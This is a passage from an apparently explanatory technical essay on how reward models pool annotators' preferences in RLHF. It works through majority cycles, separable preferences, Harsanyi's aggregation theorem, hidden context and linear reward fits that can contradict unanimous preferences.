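The model scores humorous responses above plain ones when they are long and below plain ones when they are short. If the four kinds of response were equally common in the data, humour would raise the win rate by 5 percentage points at both lengths. The interaction between humour and length comes from the mix of responses the developer chose to compare.

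### Majority voting keeps directions but can lose the ranking

A vote does not measure strength of preference, so the reversal in the humour example cannot occur. If two enthusiasts and one sceptic vote, humour wins two to one in both registers. *Pluralism, Separable Preferences, and Social Choice* (Miller, 1992) gives the general argument for separable voters, whose preferences over any group of attributes do not depend on the remaining ones. When two options share some attributes, changing those attributes in the same way in both options alters nobody's preference between them. The same people form the majority before and after, so the majority's preference is separable too.

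It need not be a ranking, however. The next table adapts an example of Miller's, with additive scores for humour and for length.

| Annotator | Humorous instead of plain | Long instead of short | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +2 | +1 | humorous long, humorous short, plain long, plain short |
| B | −4 | +1 | plain long, plain short, humorous long, humorous short |
| C | +1 | −4 | humorous short, plain short, humorous long, plain long |

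A and C outvote B on humour, and A and B outvote C on length. But B and C both prefer a plain short response to a humorous long one. The majority therefore prefers humorous long to humorous short, humorous short to plain short, and plain short to humorous long. Miller calls B and C a coalition of minorities, a term from the economist Anthony Downs. Each gives up the attribute on which they agree with the majority to get their way on the one they care about more.

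Ranking responses by their mean score produces no cycle. Plain short comes first and humorous long last, because B's and C's strong dislikes outweigh the milder opposing preferences. A reward model fitted to majority labels has no cycle either, since it gives each response a single number. It ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, and here each humorous response wins two and each plain response wins one. Within each style, the long and short responses therefore tie, although two of the three annotators prefer long ones.

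Miller shows that the combination that wins the vote on each attribute beats every other option, directly or through a chain of majority victories. One can start from any other option and replace its minority positions one at a time, and a majority prefers each new option to the one before it. If any option beats every other by majority (a Condorcet winner), it must be this combination.

With three attributes the outcome can be worse. Suppose three annotators vote separately on humour, emoji and headings, and each dislikes a different one by 3 points and likes the other two by 1 point each. Every attribute passes two to one. But a response with all three is worth −1 to everyone, and a response with none is worth 0, so the vote violates Pareto optimality. Averaging gives each attribute a value of −1/3 and so excludes all three.

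### Which majority patterns can separable voters produce?

When every voter has separable preferences, the majority preference must also be separable, but it is not otherwise restricted, so its cycles are not limited to a few kinds. In *Logrolling and a McGarvey theorem for separable tournaments*, Le Breton and Hollard (1996) proved that for yes-or-no attributes, enough separable voters can produce any separable tournament, where a tournament is a complete record of who wins each pairwise majority contest. Vidu (1999), in *An extension of a theorem on the aggregation of separable preferences*, extended this to attributes with any number of levels and to the exact margins of victory.

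Vidu's proof builds an electorate out of pairs of voters who cancel out almost everywhere. To make long responses beat short ones, take these two rankings:

- humorous long, humorous short, plain long, plain short;
- plain long, plain short, humorous long, humorous short.

Both voters prefer long to short, whether or not the response is humorous, and they disagree about every other comparison. Adding the pair raises the margin for long responses by two votes and leaves the others unchanged. A suitable pair exists for every set of comparisons that separability ties together, so one can adjust each set's margin independently. For k yes-or-no attributes, any odd number of voters from 3^k − 2 upwards is enough to produce any separable tournament. That is 7 voters for two attributes and 59,047 for ten, but particular cycles may need far fewer, as in the three-annotator example above.

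*The Likelihood of a Condorcet Winner in the Logrolling Setting* (Gehrlein, Le Breton and Lepelley, 2017) counts 8,192 separable tournaments for three yes-or-no attributes, of which only 512, or about 6%, have a Condorcet winner. But real voters are not equally likely to produce each tournament. If each of many voters independently draws a separable ranking at random, a Condorcet winner exists about 83% of the time with two attributes and 59% with three, compared with 82% and 58% when rankings need not be separable. On these assumptions, knowing that annotators score attributes separately gives a developer almost no extra assurance that a majority vote will have a clear winner. Real annotators share many opinions, so cycles may be rarer among them than among random voters.

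### Deciding one attribute at a time

Many annotators' preferences are not separable, and voting on each attribute can then select an outcome that most of them rank last. Lang and Xia (2009), in *Sequential composition of voting rules in multi-issue domains*, describe five residents deciding whether to build a swimming pool and a tennis court. Two would most like only the pool and two only the court, and all four rank building both last. The fifth wants both. If everyone votes for what their favourite plan contains, both projects pass three to two, and four residents get their worst outcome.

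Lang and Xia propose a remedy for voters who share a dependence order, which is an order of the attributes in which everyone's preference on an attribute may depend on earlier attributes but not on later ones. For a chatbot, register might come before humour. Annotators can then want jokes only in casual replies, but their choice of register can't depend on whether there will be jokes. The group votes on register, announces the result, and then votes on humour in that register. If several orders fit everyone's preferences, they all lead to the same outcome.

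This condition is much weaker than separability. Two yes-or-no attributes give four combinations, which can be strictly ranked in 24 ways. Of these rankings, 12 fit a given order of the attributes and only 8 are separable. When one attribute has many levels, the ratio of fitting rankings to separable ones grows exponentially with the number of levels. The procedure also saves effort, since the group needs only ten votes to choose among the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes.

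Lang and Xia prove that sequential majority voting on yes-or-no attributes selects the Condorcet winner whenever one exists, and never selects an option that loses to every other. It treats voters equally if each separate vote does. Three weaknesses remain:

- The winner can lose badly to another combination. In one of their examples all five voters are separable, but four of them prefer the exact opposite of the combination that wins on each attribute.
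- The outcome can violate Pareto optimality, as in the vote on humour, emoji and headings. Lang and Xia cite a theorem by Jean-Pierre Benoit and Lewis Kornhauser that, with three or more attributes, only dictatorships avoid this when each attribute has its own vote.
- A voter can sometimes gain by voting insincerely on an early attribute in order to influence later votes.

If everyone gives earlier attributes absolute priority over later ones, so that no gain in humour could make up for the wrong register, the cycles disappear from the top of the ranking. The sequential majority winner is then always the Condorcet winner. Few people rank whole responses this way, though it may fit attributes such as safety.

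A developer cannot replace ordinary label pooling with separate votes on each attribute and count on the same result. *Vote and aggregation in combinatorial domains with structured preferences* (Lang, 2006) proves that no set of separate votes on the attributes always agrees with a positional scoring rule, which awards points by rank. Label pooling follows one such rule, the Borda rule, when annotators choose without noise and the developer compares all responses equally often.

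The annotators may also have incompatible orders. If one person's taste in humour depends on register and another's taste in register depends on humour, the union of their dependence graphs (the same construction as for shared beliefs) contains a cycle and no safe order exists. The alternative is to vote on whole combinations. Lukasiewicz and Malizia (2018), in *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets*, show that this is computationally hard when each voter's preferences are given as a compact table of conditional preferences. Checking whether a majority prefers one combination to another is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Deciding whether any combination is unbeaten is harder still. Personal reward models would make the pairwise check easy, because each compares two responses by subtracting their scores, but the number of combinations to search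 would still grow exponentially with the number of attributes.

### Weights that depend on the prompt

Some reward models score attributes separately and let the prompt decide how much each score counts. *Mecellem Models* (2026), a paper on language models for Turkish law, describes a reward model called Muhakim with five scores for legal quality:

score = sum over k of α_k(prompt) × s_k(response).

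A gating network takes the prompt as input and outputs the weights α_k, which are non-negative and sum to one. It is trained on pairs of responses in which one is preferred. The weights are constant for any given prompt, so the reward is a sum of five terms with no interaction between the scores.

The trade-offs change across prompts. Suppose one answer scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for clarity, and another scores 0.6 and 0.8. On a prompt that weights accuracy at 0.8 and clarity at 0.2, the more accurate answer wins by 0.80 to 0.64. On a prompt with weights of 0.3 and 0.7, the clearer answer wins by 0.74 to 0.55. If we treat the type of prompt as one more attribute, it interacts with accuracy and clarity, so the reward is not additively separable over the longer list of attributes. This does no harm in training, because the policy only chooses between responses to the same prompt.

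Since the weights cannot be negative, a higher score on an attribute can raise a response's reward or leave it unchanged, but never lower it. The enthusiast and the sceptic each fit this form separately, with a higher score meaning more humorous for the enthusiast and plainer for the sceptic. If the prompt sets the register and a single score measures humour, the form cannot represent their mean, which needs a positive weight on humour for casual prompts and a negative one for formal prompts. If all annotators agree on what counts as better on each attribute and differ only in their weights, the mean keeps the form, with the weights for each prompt averaged across annotators.

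Muhakim's five separate scores come from one shared encoder, the network that reads the response, and the formula allows the clarity score to depend on accuracy. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) treats such links as an advantage. It proves that if the attribute scores correlate positively with an overall preference score, raising the overall score also raises the guaranteed minimum of the attribute scores. A sum of separate scores is additively separable in the underlying attributes only if each score depends only on its own attribute or combines several attributes additively.

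Extra steps around the sum can also undo separability. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes an image-generation method that adds three equally weighted scores after applying a prompt-dependent gate and a veto against reward hacking. The gate acts like a prompt-dependent weight. A veto can make attributes of a single response interact. If a violation on one attribute cancels the credit for another, the second attribute matters only when the violation is absent.

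Prompt-dependent weights can also apply to groups of people instead of attributes. *MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary comparisons to learn a reward function for each hidden group of annotators, and a network that estimates each group's share from the prompt. It then averages the groups' choice probabilities, which makes it a linear pool, not a sum of scores. Suppose two groups have equal shares for a prompt, and their rewards are 2a and 2b. Adding either attribute alone raises a response's pooled log-odds of winning by 0.80, but adding both raises them by 2.00 instead of 1.60, so the pool is not additive for that prompt even though each group's reward is.

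A more radical version lets the weights depend on the responses. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes ideal human judgment as using attributes and weights that can be inferred only from the prompt and the two responses together. This is plausible, since people often notice whichever attribute differs most. But such a judge may have no single score for each response. Suppose responses A, B and C score (3, 1, 2), (2, 3, 1) and (1, 2, 3) on three attributes. If the first attribute decides between A and B, the second between B and C, and the third between C and A, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. So one annotator can produce the same kind of cycle as a majority vote, even before any pooling.

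## If every annotator is indifferent under given conditions, is the pooled model?

If every annotator is indifferent between two responses under given conditions, the pooled model is too, as long as the developer pools scores response by response. Pooling labels doesn't guarantee this, because the result also depends on which pairs the annotators compared. If the pooled model must also share the annotators' indifference between random mixtures of responses, the developer has to use a weighted sum of scores. Even a weighted sum can mislead when annotators disagree about facts.

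### Equal scores give equal pooled scores

Suppose no annotator cares about tone in inaccurate responses, so each gives a warm falsehood and a curt one the same score. If the pooled reward is a function of the individual rewards, it is also the same for both responses, because the function has the same inputs. This argument applies to any two responses that every annotator scores equally, so score pooling satisfies Pareto indifference for single responses.

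The linear pool also preserves indifference. Annotators who follow the Luce model pick two equally scored responses equally often from any menu, so the averaged probabilities of the two responses are equal too. A majority vote preserves indifference only if annotators can declare a tie. If three indifferent annotators have to choose and each tosses a coin, one response always gets a majority, and a quarter of the time it gets all three votes.

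The annotators must be indifferent under the same conditions, since even one who prefers warmth in inaccurate responses tips the mean towards it.

Reward models learned from finite data almost never produce exact ties, and the cautious formulas tend to break near-ties in favour of the response whose reward is estimated more precisely. Suppose a warm falsehood and a curt one both have a true reward of 0, and five models estimate each reward with independent, normally distributed errors. Suppose also that warm falsehoods are rarer in the training data, so the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for the warm response and 0.2 for the curt one. The lowest of the five scores is then −0.58 on average for the warm response and −0.23 for the curt one. Worst-case pooling therefore tends to favour the curt response, although the mean has no such bias.

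### Ties that come from disagreement

The converse fails, because a pooled model can be indifferent between two responses when no annotator is. If one annotator prefers y to y' by 1 point and another prefers y' by 1 point, the mean gap is 0. The linear pool gives y a probability of 50%, and a model fitted to equal shares of their labels gives both responses the same reward.

The difference between an indifferent population and an evenly split one matters to a developer who cares how evenly a response pleases people. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to every annotator with one worth 3 to half of them and 1 to the other half. The means are equal, but the product of two annotators' rewards, one from each half, is 4 for the first response and 3 for the second, so this measure favours broad approval. A developer cannot tell the two populations apart from a single comparison per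 annotator.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, work out which extra data would. They show that an even split of anonymous forced choices fits three populations equally well: one in which everybody chooses at random, one in which two equal camps always disagree, and one in which everybody would decline to choose if they could. Asking the same people twice reveals the camps. Let m_i be the probability that annotator i picks y minus the probability that they pick y', and let τ be the variance of m_i across annotators. Then

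(chance that labels from two random annotators differ) − (chance that two labels from one annotator differ) = τ/2.

For a population split evenly between gaps of +1 and −1, these chances are 50% and 39%. If every annotator is indifferent, both are 50%. Distinguishing random choice from a tie still requires an option to abstain, even when questions are repeated.

Such data can be expensive to collect. The worst-case guarantee of Saravanan and colleagues requires about 15,000 repeated questions and 61,000 ordinary labels to classify a single pair of responses with 95% confidence when the true values lie 0.1 from the decision thresholds. Their simulations needed far fewer, with 512 ordinary labels and at most 64 of each richer kind per pair, but the simulations had wider margins and used only synthetic data.

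### How pooled labels can separate equivalent responses

The two annotators discussed earlier have choice weights of (8, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 7) for a, b and c, and no reward function fits their averaged choices. Suppose we add a response a' that each annotator values exactly as much as a. For example, a could be a curt falsehood and a' a warm version of it. Suppose also that the data contain only comparisons of a with b, b with c, and c with a'.

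| Pair | Pooled win rate of the first | Fitted reward gap |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 61.1% | 0.4520 |
| c over b | 63.9% | 0.5705 |
| a' over c | 50.7% | 0.0278 |

With b's reward set to 0, the fitted rewards are 0.452 for a, 0.571 for c and 0.598 for a'. The model scores a' above a by 0.146, although both annotators are indifferent between them. If the reference policy generates both equally often and β = 5, the trained policy would generate a' about twice as often as a.

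The training loss would not reveal the error. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* shows that the Bradley-Terry loss equals a constant plus a multiple of the average divergence between the true and fitted choice probabilities, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. The pair a and a' never appears, so it has no weight, and the model fits the other three pairs perfectly. For a single Bradley-Terry annotator, the reward gaps along any chain of comparisons sum to the gap between its endpoints, so a and a' would get equal scores. Averaged choice probabilities lack this property, which causes the error.

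Comparing all pairs equally often removes the gap. The responses a and a' then have the same average win rate, and by the first-order condition behind the Borda theorem, equal win rates mean equal rewards. The fit gives both a reward of 0.49. More generally, removing the gap requires comparing a and a' with the same other responses in the same proportions. Adding comparisons between a and a' to the chain, as often as each of the other pairs, only shrinks the gap from 0.146 to about 0.035.

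These calculations assume the model can give each response any score. A real reward model computes its scores from the text, so it may score a and a' alike because they are worded alike, whether or not the annotators are indifferent between them.

### Indifference that depends on something unobserved

A reward model cannot adjust its scores for a condition it does not observe. The hidden context that Siththaranjan and colleagues study may be the annotator's identity, the annotator's instructions, or a fact about the response that the model cannot detect.

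Suppose every annotator prefers warmth by 2 points in accurate responses and is indifferent to tone in inaccurate ones, but the model cannot distinguish accurate responses from inaccurate ones. If half the comparisons are between accurate responses and half are between inaccurate ones, the warm response wins 88% of the accurate comparisons and 50% of the inaccurate ones, or 69% overall. The fitted model therefore scores warm responses 0.80 points higher, whether or not they are accurate. This is harmless unless annotators care about something else in inaccurate responses. If they prefer short inaccurate responses to long ones by 0.5 points, for example, the model will reverse their preference by scoring a long, warm inaccurate response above a short, curt one.

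When the hidden context is who the annotator is, a tiny change in some annotators' preferences can reverse the pooled model's preference. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly have high incomes and little use for information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and the other 20% always prefer responses that mention the grant. If high-income users are indifferent and pick at random, responses that mention it win 60% of comparisons. If they like such responses very slightly less and always choose accordingly, the figure drops to 20%, and the model learns to avoid mentioning the grant.

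Siththaranjan and colleagues identify one case in which label pooling ranks responses by their mean utility. If each response's utility is its mean plus a deviation due to hidden context, the deviations must be independent and identically distributed across responses, subject to a mild condition on the distribution's shape. Conditional indifference violates this requirement because the hidden factor matters for some responses and not for others. In their synthetic experiment, which has this structure, options are numbers x between 0 and 1. An option below 0.8 is worth x to everyone, while an option at 0.8 or above is worth 2x to half the population and nothing to the other half. The mean utility is always x, but the learned scores followed the Borda ranking, which ranks 0.9 and 0.4 equally. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the mean-utility ranking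 from such comparisons, however many there are.

Distributional preference learning fits a distribution of scores to each response instead of a single score. One test used an Anthropic dataset in which half the labels are for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the text of the response explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% for the two combined, so the method detected the hidden context. A standard reward model trained on the combined data scored a harmful response above a safe one for 25% of jailbreak prompts, which are prompts designed to elicit harmful answers. In another version of the method, ranking responses by a very low quantile of the fitted distribution cut this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by only 2 percentage points.

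Saravanan and colleagues show that anonymous labels for a single pair do not reveal whether a tie comes from disagreement. A wide distribution can suggest that it does, but the method must infer that width from other comparisons and from its assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Other remedies collect more information. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes work that recommends three-way feedback when groups with different preferences are not labelled. Halpern and colleagues report that, under some structural conditions, two comparisons per annotator can be enough to identify the mix of preferences.

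If the developer can record the context, the model can use it as an input. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) does this for judgments about who should receive humanitarian aid first. Its model has eight sets of weights on seven ethical criteria, and a gating network mixes them according to the participant's context. One group's indifference to a criterion can then survive alongside another group's concern for it. So far Nowak has trained the model only on synthetic data.

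### Harsanyi's theorem

Score pooling respects shared indifference between single responses for any formula f. The choice narrows sharply if we extend the requirement to lotteries, which are random draws from a set of responses. A trained policy is a lottery in this sense. The economist John Harsanyi proved the central result in 1955, and Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it for AI agents. It has three premises:

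- Every individual ranks lotteries by expected utility, the probability-weighted mean of the utilities of the outcomes.
- The pooled preference also ranks lotteries by expected utility.
- Pareto indifference holds for lotteries and not only for single responses.

The pooled utility V of any lottery p must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities plus a constant:

V(p) = c + w_1 V_1(p) + ... + w_n V_n(p).

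Pareto indifference implies that if each individual's utility is the same for two lotteries, the pooled utility is too. So we can write the pooled utility of a lottery p as V(p) = F(V_1(p), ..., V_n(p)) for some function F. If we toss a coin, fair or biased, to choose between two lotteries, each individual's utility is the average of their utilities for the two, weighted by the coin's probabilities. The pooled utility must be the same weighted average of the two pooled utilities. F therefore preserves weighted averages, and the only functions that do this are weighted sums plus a constant.

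Pitis stresses that the same weights apply in every situation and to every policy. The theorem does not determine the weights, and some may be zero or even negative. Pitis accepts this, since a group might reasonably oppose the wishes of a sociopath when everyone else is indifferent. Requiring the pooled preference to also follow unanimous strict preferences rules out negative weights. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) notes that if users must also be treated equally, the result is the plain sum of utilities.

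McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2019), in *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness*, prove a version of the theorem for people who cannot compare some options or who value some goods infinitely more than others. The same algebra yields the linear pool when the individuals' probabilities replace their utilities. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the pooled preference violates the Pareto condition only slightly, it is still close to a weighted sum.

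A more serious gap for RLHF is that Bradley-Terry rewards may not be the kind of utilities Harsanyi's theorem requires. They measure how consistently a person picks one response over another, whereas Harsanyi's utilities reflect choices between lotteries. An annotator's rewards could rank all responses correctly and still wrongly predict which gambles that person would accept. The theorem supports averaging rewards only if the two scales agree.

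### Worst-case pooling and weights that vary

Worst-case pooling must violate one of the premises, as a small example shows.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| y' | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| z | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin toss between y and y' | 1 | 1 | 0 or 1 |

Both annotators are indifferent between z and the coin toss. If the developer takes the minimum score for each response and trains on the expected value of that minimum, the coin toss scores 0 and z scores 1, which violates Pareto indifference. If the developer instead takes the minimum of the two annotators' expected scores, the coin toss scores 1, the same as z. But the pooled preference then ranks a toss between two responses above either response, so it no longer follows expected utility. Peitler and Schlag note that the group's preference also fails to follow expected utility under an egalitarian rule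 proposed by Yves Sprumont.

The same dilemma arises for every formula that transforms individual scores non-linearly before adding them, including the sum of log-sigmoids that Wang and colleagues use. This need not count against such formulas. The coin toss always leaves one annotator with 0 and z never does, so a developer who wants to avoid leaving any annotator with 0 has a reason to reject Pareto indifference for lotteries.

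Weights that vary by prompt are harder to defend when they are weights on people. Suppose half the prompts are medical and half ask for poems. Annotator 1 has a weight of 0.8 on medical prompts and 0.2 on poems, and annotator 2 has the reverse. The table shows how a change in the chatbot's responses would alter their scores.

| | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Pooled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical prompts | +1 | −1.5 | +0.5 |
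| Poems | −1.5 | +1 | +0.5 |
| Average | −0.25 | −0.25 | +0.5 |

The change raises the pooled score on both kinds of prompt, so training would favour it, even though it makes each annotator worse off on average. This cannot happen with constant weights. Normalising each annotator's scores over the current menu creates the same risk, because it changes the weights from one menu to the next.

The objection has less force against weights on attributes, as in the Turkish legal model, since accuracy and clarity, unlike annotators, cannot be made worse off. It also has less force if annotator 1 has the larger weight on medical prompts because of medical training. Annotator 2's loss of 1.5 may then reflect a false belief about which advice works, and Harsanyi's theorem does not allow for differences in belief.

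### When annotators disagree about the facts

Harsanyi assumes that individuals agree on the probabilities in every lottery. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) shows how unanimity can mislead without this assumption. Two gentlemen consider a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at 0, and each is 85% sure that he will win. Each therefore expects 0.85 × 1 − 0.15 × 5 = 0.10 from the duel, so both prefer to fight. But they cannot both be right about who is likely to win. The economist Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement, in which opposite tastes and opposite beliefs cancel out, spurious unanimity.

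Annotators can agree in the same way. Suppose a chatbot recommends a housing policy. A tenant likes the response because they expect the policy to lower rents, and a landlord likes it because they expect the policy to raise them. With the duellists' numbers, their mean score favours the recommendation by 0.10. If we average their beliefs and tastes separately, each outcome has a probability of 50% and a mean utility of −2, so the recommendation is worth −2.

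The algebra explains why no choice of weights solves the problem in general. The weighted sum of expected utilities contains terms of the form

w_1 P_1(s) u_1(x) + ... + w_n P_n(s) u_n(x),

where P_i(s) is the probability that individual i gives to a state of the world s, and u_i(x) is the utility of the outcome x in that state. For the group to have one set of beliefs and one set of tastes, this sum must equal a single product P(s) × u(x). If tastes are sufficiently diverse, that requires everyone with a non-zero weight to hold the same beliefs. Mongin proved in 1995 that Harsanyi's theorem breaks down for this reason.

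Allowing for vaguer beliefs helps little. Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, considers people who find some probability distributions more plausible than others without settling on one. Even if their views differ only slightly, some individuals must still get zero weight unless there is a distribution that all of them consider most plausible.

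Gilboa and colleagues respond by restricting the Pareto condition to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. They prove that the group's utilities must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its beliefs a linear pool of individual beliefs. Under this restriction, the group no longer has to respect the agreement to duel. Pivato and Tchouante (2024), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, object that people may agree on a probability only because each lacks information that another has. They also argue that one theorem should not settle how to pool both beliefs and utilities, because pooling beliefs is a problem about evidence and pooling utilities is a problem about ethics. Their Pareto conditions treat the two separately, and the condition for utilities yields a weighted sum without restricting the group's beliefs.

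For reward models, this is a reason to ask annotators about facts and values separately. Suppose two annotators are indifferent to tone in inaccurate responses but disagree about whether a response is accurate. The first is 90% sure that it is and values warmth in an accurate response at 3. The second is 10% sure and values it at −1. Their expected gains from a warmer tone are 2.7 and −0.1, so a warmer tone raises the mean score by 1.3. Averaging their beliefs and values separately, then multiplying, gives 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The mean score rises by more because the annotator who likes warmth also thinks the response is accurate. The same kind of covariance creates correlations in a linear pool.

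If a fact-check then shows that the response is inaccurate, both annotators would be indifferent to its tone, and the pooled gap should fall to 0. A developer who has only the annotators' overall scores cannot make that correction, because the scores do not show how much of each gap came from a belief.

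## Can one score of the same form still represent the pooled preferences?

If the developer pools scores, one score per response represents the pooled preferences by construction. Often no set of scores can reproduce pooled choice probabilities or votes exactly, so a reward model trained on pooled labels can only approximate them. The approximation gets worse when the model must compute its scores from a limited set of features. The model can then score one response below another even though every annotator prefers the first.

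### Cycles in pooled comparisons

Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses in the order y1, y2, y3, a third in the order y2, y3, y1, and a third in the order y3, y1, y2. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, known as Condorcet's paradox. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, which one score per response can describe. But two thirds of the annotators prefer y1 to y2, two thirds prefer y2 to y3, and two thirds prefer y3 to y1.

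Dong and colleagues express the conflict in log-odds. A win rate of 2/3 has log-odds of log 2, or about 0.69, so a Bradley-Terry reward would need a gap of 0.69 between y1 and y2, between y2 and y3, and between y3 and y1. The gaps of any reward add up to 0 around this loop, but the three log-odds add up to 3 log 2, or about 2.08. The best fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair.

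Averaging scores can produce the same tie. If each annotator gives 1, 0 and −1 to their first, second and third choices, every response has a mean score of 0. This tie is the pooled preference under score pooling, but it is an error under label pooling, because the model predicts that annotators choose y1 over y2 50% of the time when they actually do so 67% of the time.

Pooled preferences can fail to fit a single score even when they contain no cycle. The two earlier annotators, with choice weights (8, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 7), jointly prefer a to c, c to b, and a to b. These preferences form a consistent order, but no Bradley-Terry reward matches the pooled choices.

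### What the representation hides

A reward model first converts a text into a list of numbers, its representation, and then computes the score from that list. Two responses with the same representation always get the same score. Dong and colleagues use this to split the excess loss, which is the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss any predictor could reach, including predictors that use no scores. Let p be the pooled win probability for a pair, and let p_rep be the average of p over all pairs that the representation cannot distinguish from this one. Then

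excess loss = mean of KL(p, p_rep) + mean of KL(p_rep, sigmoid(r(y) − r(y'))).

The first term, the embedding loss, measures the information the representation discards. The second, the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any score. The same split applies to direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

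In the example, the three responses in the cycle have the features (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). A model that uses both features distinguishes all three responses, so its embedding loss is 0, and its agreement cost is 0.057 for each pair of different responses. A model that uses only the first feature does not distinguish y1 from y3. Since y1 beats y2 two times out of three and y3 beats y2 one time out of three, p_rep is 1/2 for every pair, and a constant score fits perfectly. The agreement cost is now 0 but the embedding loss is 0.057, so adding the second feature moves the loss from the embedding term to the agreement term without reducing it.

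Dong and colleagues also derive a lower bound on the agreement cost from cycles. Let C be the sum of the log-odds around a loop of three responses. The gaps of any reward sum to 0 around the loop, so its errors on the three pairs must sum to C. For rewards whose predictions are no more extreme than p_rep, the agreement cost is at least

(1/18) × mean over random triples of (C² × the smallest p_rep × (1 − p_rep) of the three pairs).

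If we draw responses at random and allow repeats, this gives at least 0.012 for the example, compared with an actual cost of 0.038.

Dong and colleagues tested the split on synthetic preferences and three real datasets: Jester (ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of sushi types) and MT-Bench (human judgments of chatbot dialogues). They represented the items with pretrained sentence encoders and varied the number of dimensions. As the number of dimensions increased, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. The sum of the two was often lowest at an intermediate number of dimensions.

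Disagreement between annotators cannot explain that minimum on its own. If a richer representation keeps every distinction that a poorer one makes, the richer model can give equal scores to the responses that the poorer one merges, so its best attainable loss is never higher. A rise in the total must come from something else, such as a fit that stops short of the optimum or an extra restriction on the reward. When a coarser representation merges the responses in a cycle, the cycle no longer appears in the model's input, but the annotators still disagree.

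Training the representation and the reward together doesn't solve the problem either. Dong and colleagues study a training loop that gives high-reward responses more weight in each new round of data. Neither term of the excess loss is guaranteed to fall, and the process can settle only when the reward is constant on the data. In their synthetic experiment, total excess loss rose over ten rounds.

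### How common are cycles?

Xiao and colleagues cite a theorem by Kaizhao Liu and colleagues showing that even with three annotators, the probability of a majority cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. To see why this can happen, suppose the three annotators rank responses independently and every order is equally likely. For any three responses, 12 of the 216 combinations of rankings produce a cycle, which is 1 in 18. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triples, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 43%. With 300 responses, it is over 99%.

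In this simple model with three responses, the chance of a cycle levels off at about 9% as the number of annotators grows. Adding annotators is therefore not enough to reach the theorem's limit, although Dong and colleagues describe it as a limit in the number of annotators.

Random rankings probably overstate the problem, since real annotators agree about many responses. One cycle among 300 responses may also matter little. In the model with three annotators, only 1 in 18 triples of responses forms a cycle on average, no matter how many responses there are.

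Xiao and colleagues offer another reason why RLHF works well despite such cycles. In practice, a pair of responses usually has only one label, so one response's win rate over the other in the data is 0 or 1. If some response beats every other one in the data, the fitted model gives it the highest score. But this guarantee applies only to the labels the developer collected. If 60% of people prefer y to y', a single label will still favour y' 40% of the time.

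### Averaging linear rewards

A reward model can also lose a more specific form that all the annotators share. Suppose annotator i's reward is a weighted sum of features,

r_i(y) = θ_i · x(y),

where x(y) lists the features of response y, θ_i lists the annotator's weights, and the dot means multiplying each feature by its weight and adding up. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, combine such rewards by averaging the weights, which keeps the result linear in the same features, and cite Harsanyi's theorem in support.

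The mean reward also preserves unanimous preferences. If every annotator prefers y to y', then θ_i · (x(y) − x(y')) is positive for every i, and so is its average.

To compute this mean, the developer needs enough comparisons from each annotator to estimate that person's weights. Annotators who can influence the weights also have a reason to exaggerate, because larger weights affect the mean more. Wojtowicz and colleagues remove this incentive with rules that use only the direction of each person's preference on each question.

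### How a linear fit can oppose everyone

Fitting one linear reward to everyone's labels avoids estimating personal weights, but the fitted reward may violate a unanimous preference. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved this in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* for a broad class of training losses, including the logistic loss and every other strictly convex loss that can fall below its value at a tie. They assume that every annotator's ranking comes from a linear reward in the same features and that the data contain everyone's full ranking, so neither non-linear tastes nor missing labels cause the failure.

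In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat written principles as the voters, but the mathematics is the same for people. In an example adapted from their construction, two thirds of the annotators judge only by helpfulness and one third only by harmlessness. The annotators compare all pairs equally often.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Fitted reward |
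|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.02 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 0.38 |
| D | 5 | −8 | 0.86 |

All annotators prefer B to A. On every other pair, two thirds of them choose the more helpful response and one third choose the more harmless one. The linear reward with the lowest logistic loss has a weight of about −0.07 on helpfulness and −0.15 on harmlessness, although no annotator dislikes either quality. The mean of the annotators' rewards would have weights of 2/3 and 1/3.

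The error on A and B is tiny, since the model predicts that B wins 49% of the time. But a reward model also has to score new responses. A response 5 points better than A on both features would get a reward 1.1 lower than A's, so training on this reward would favour responses that are worse on both.

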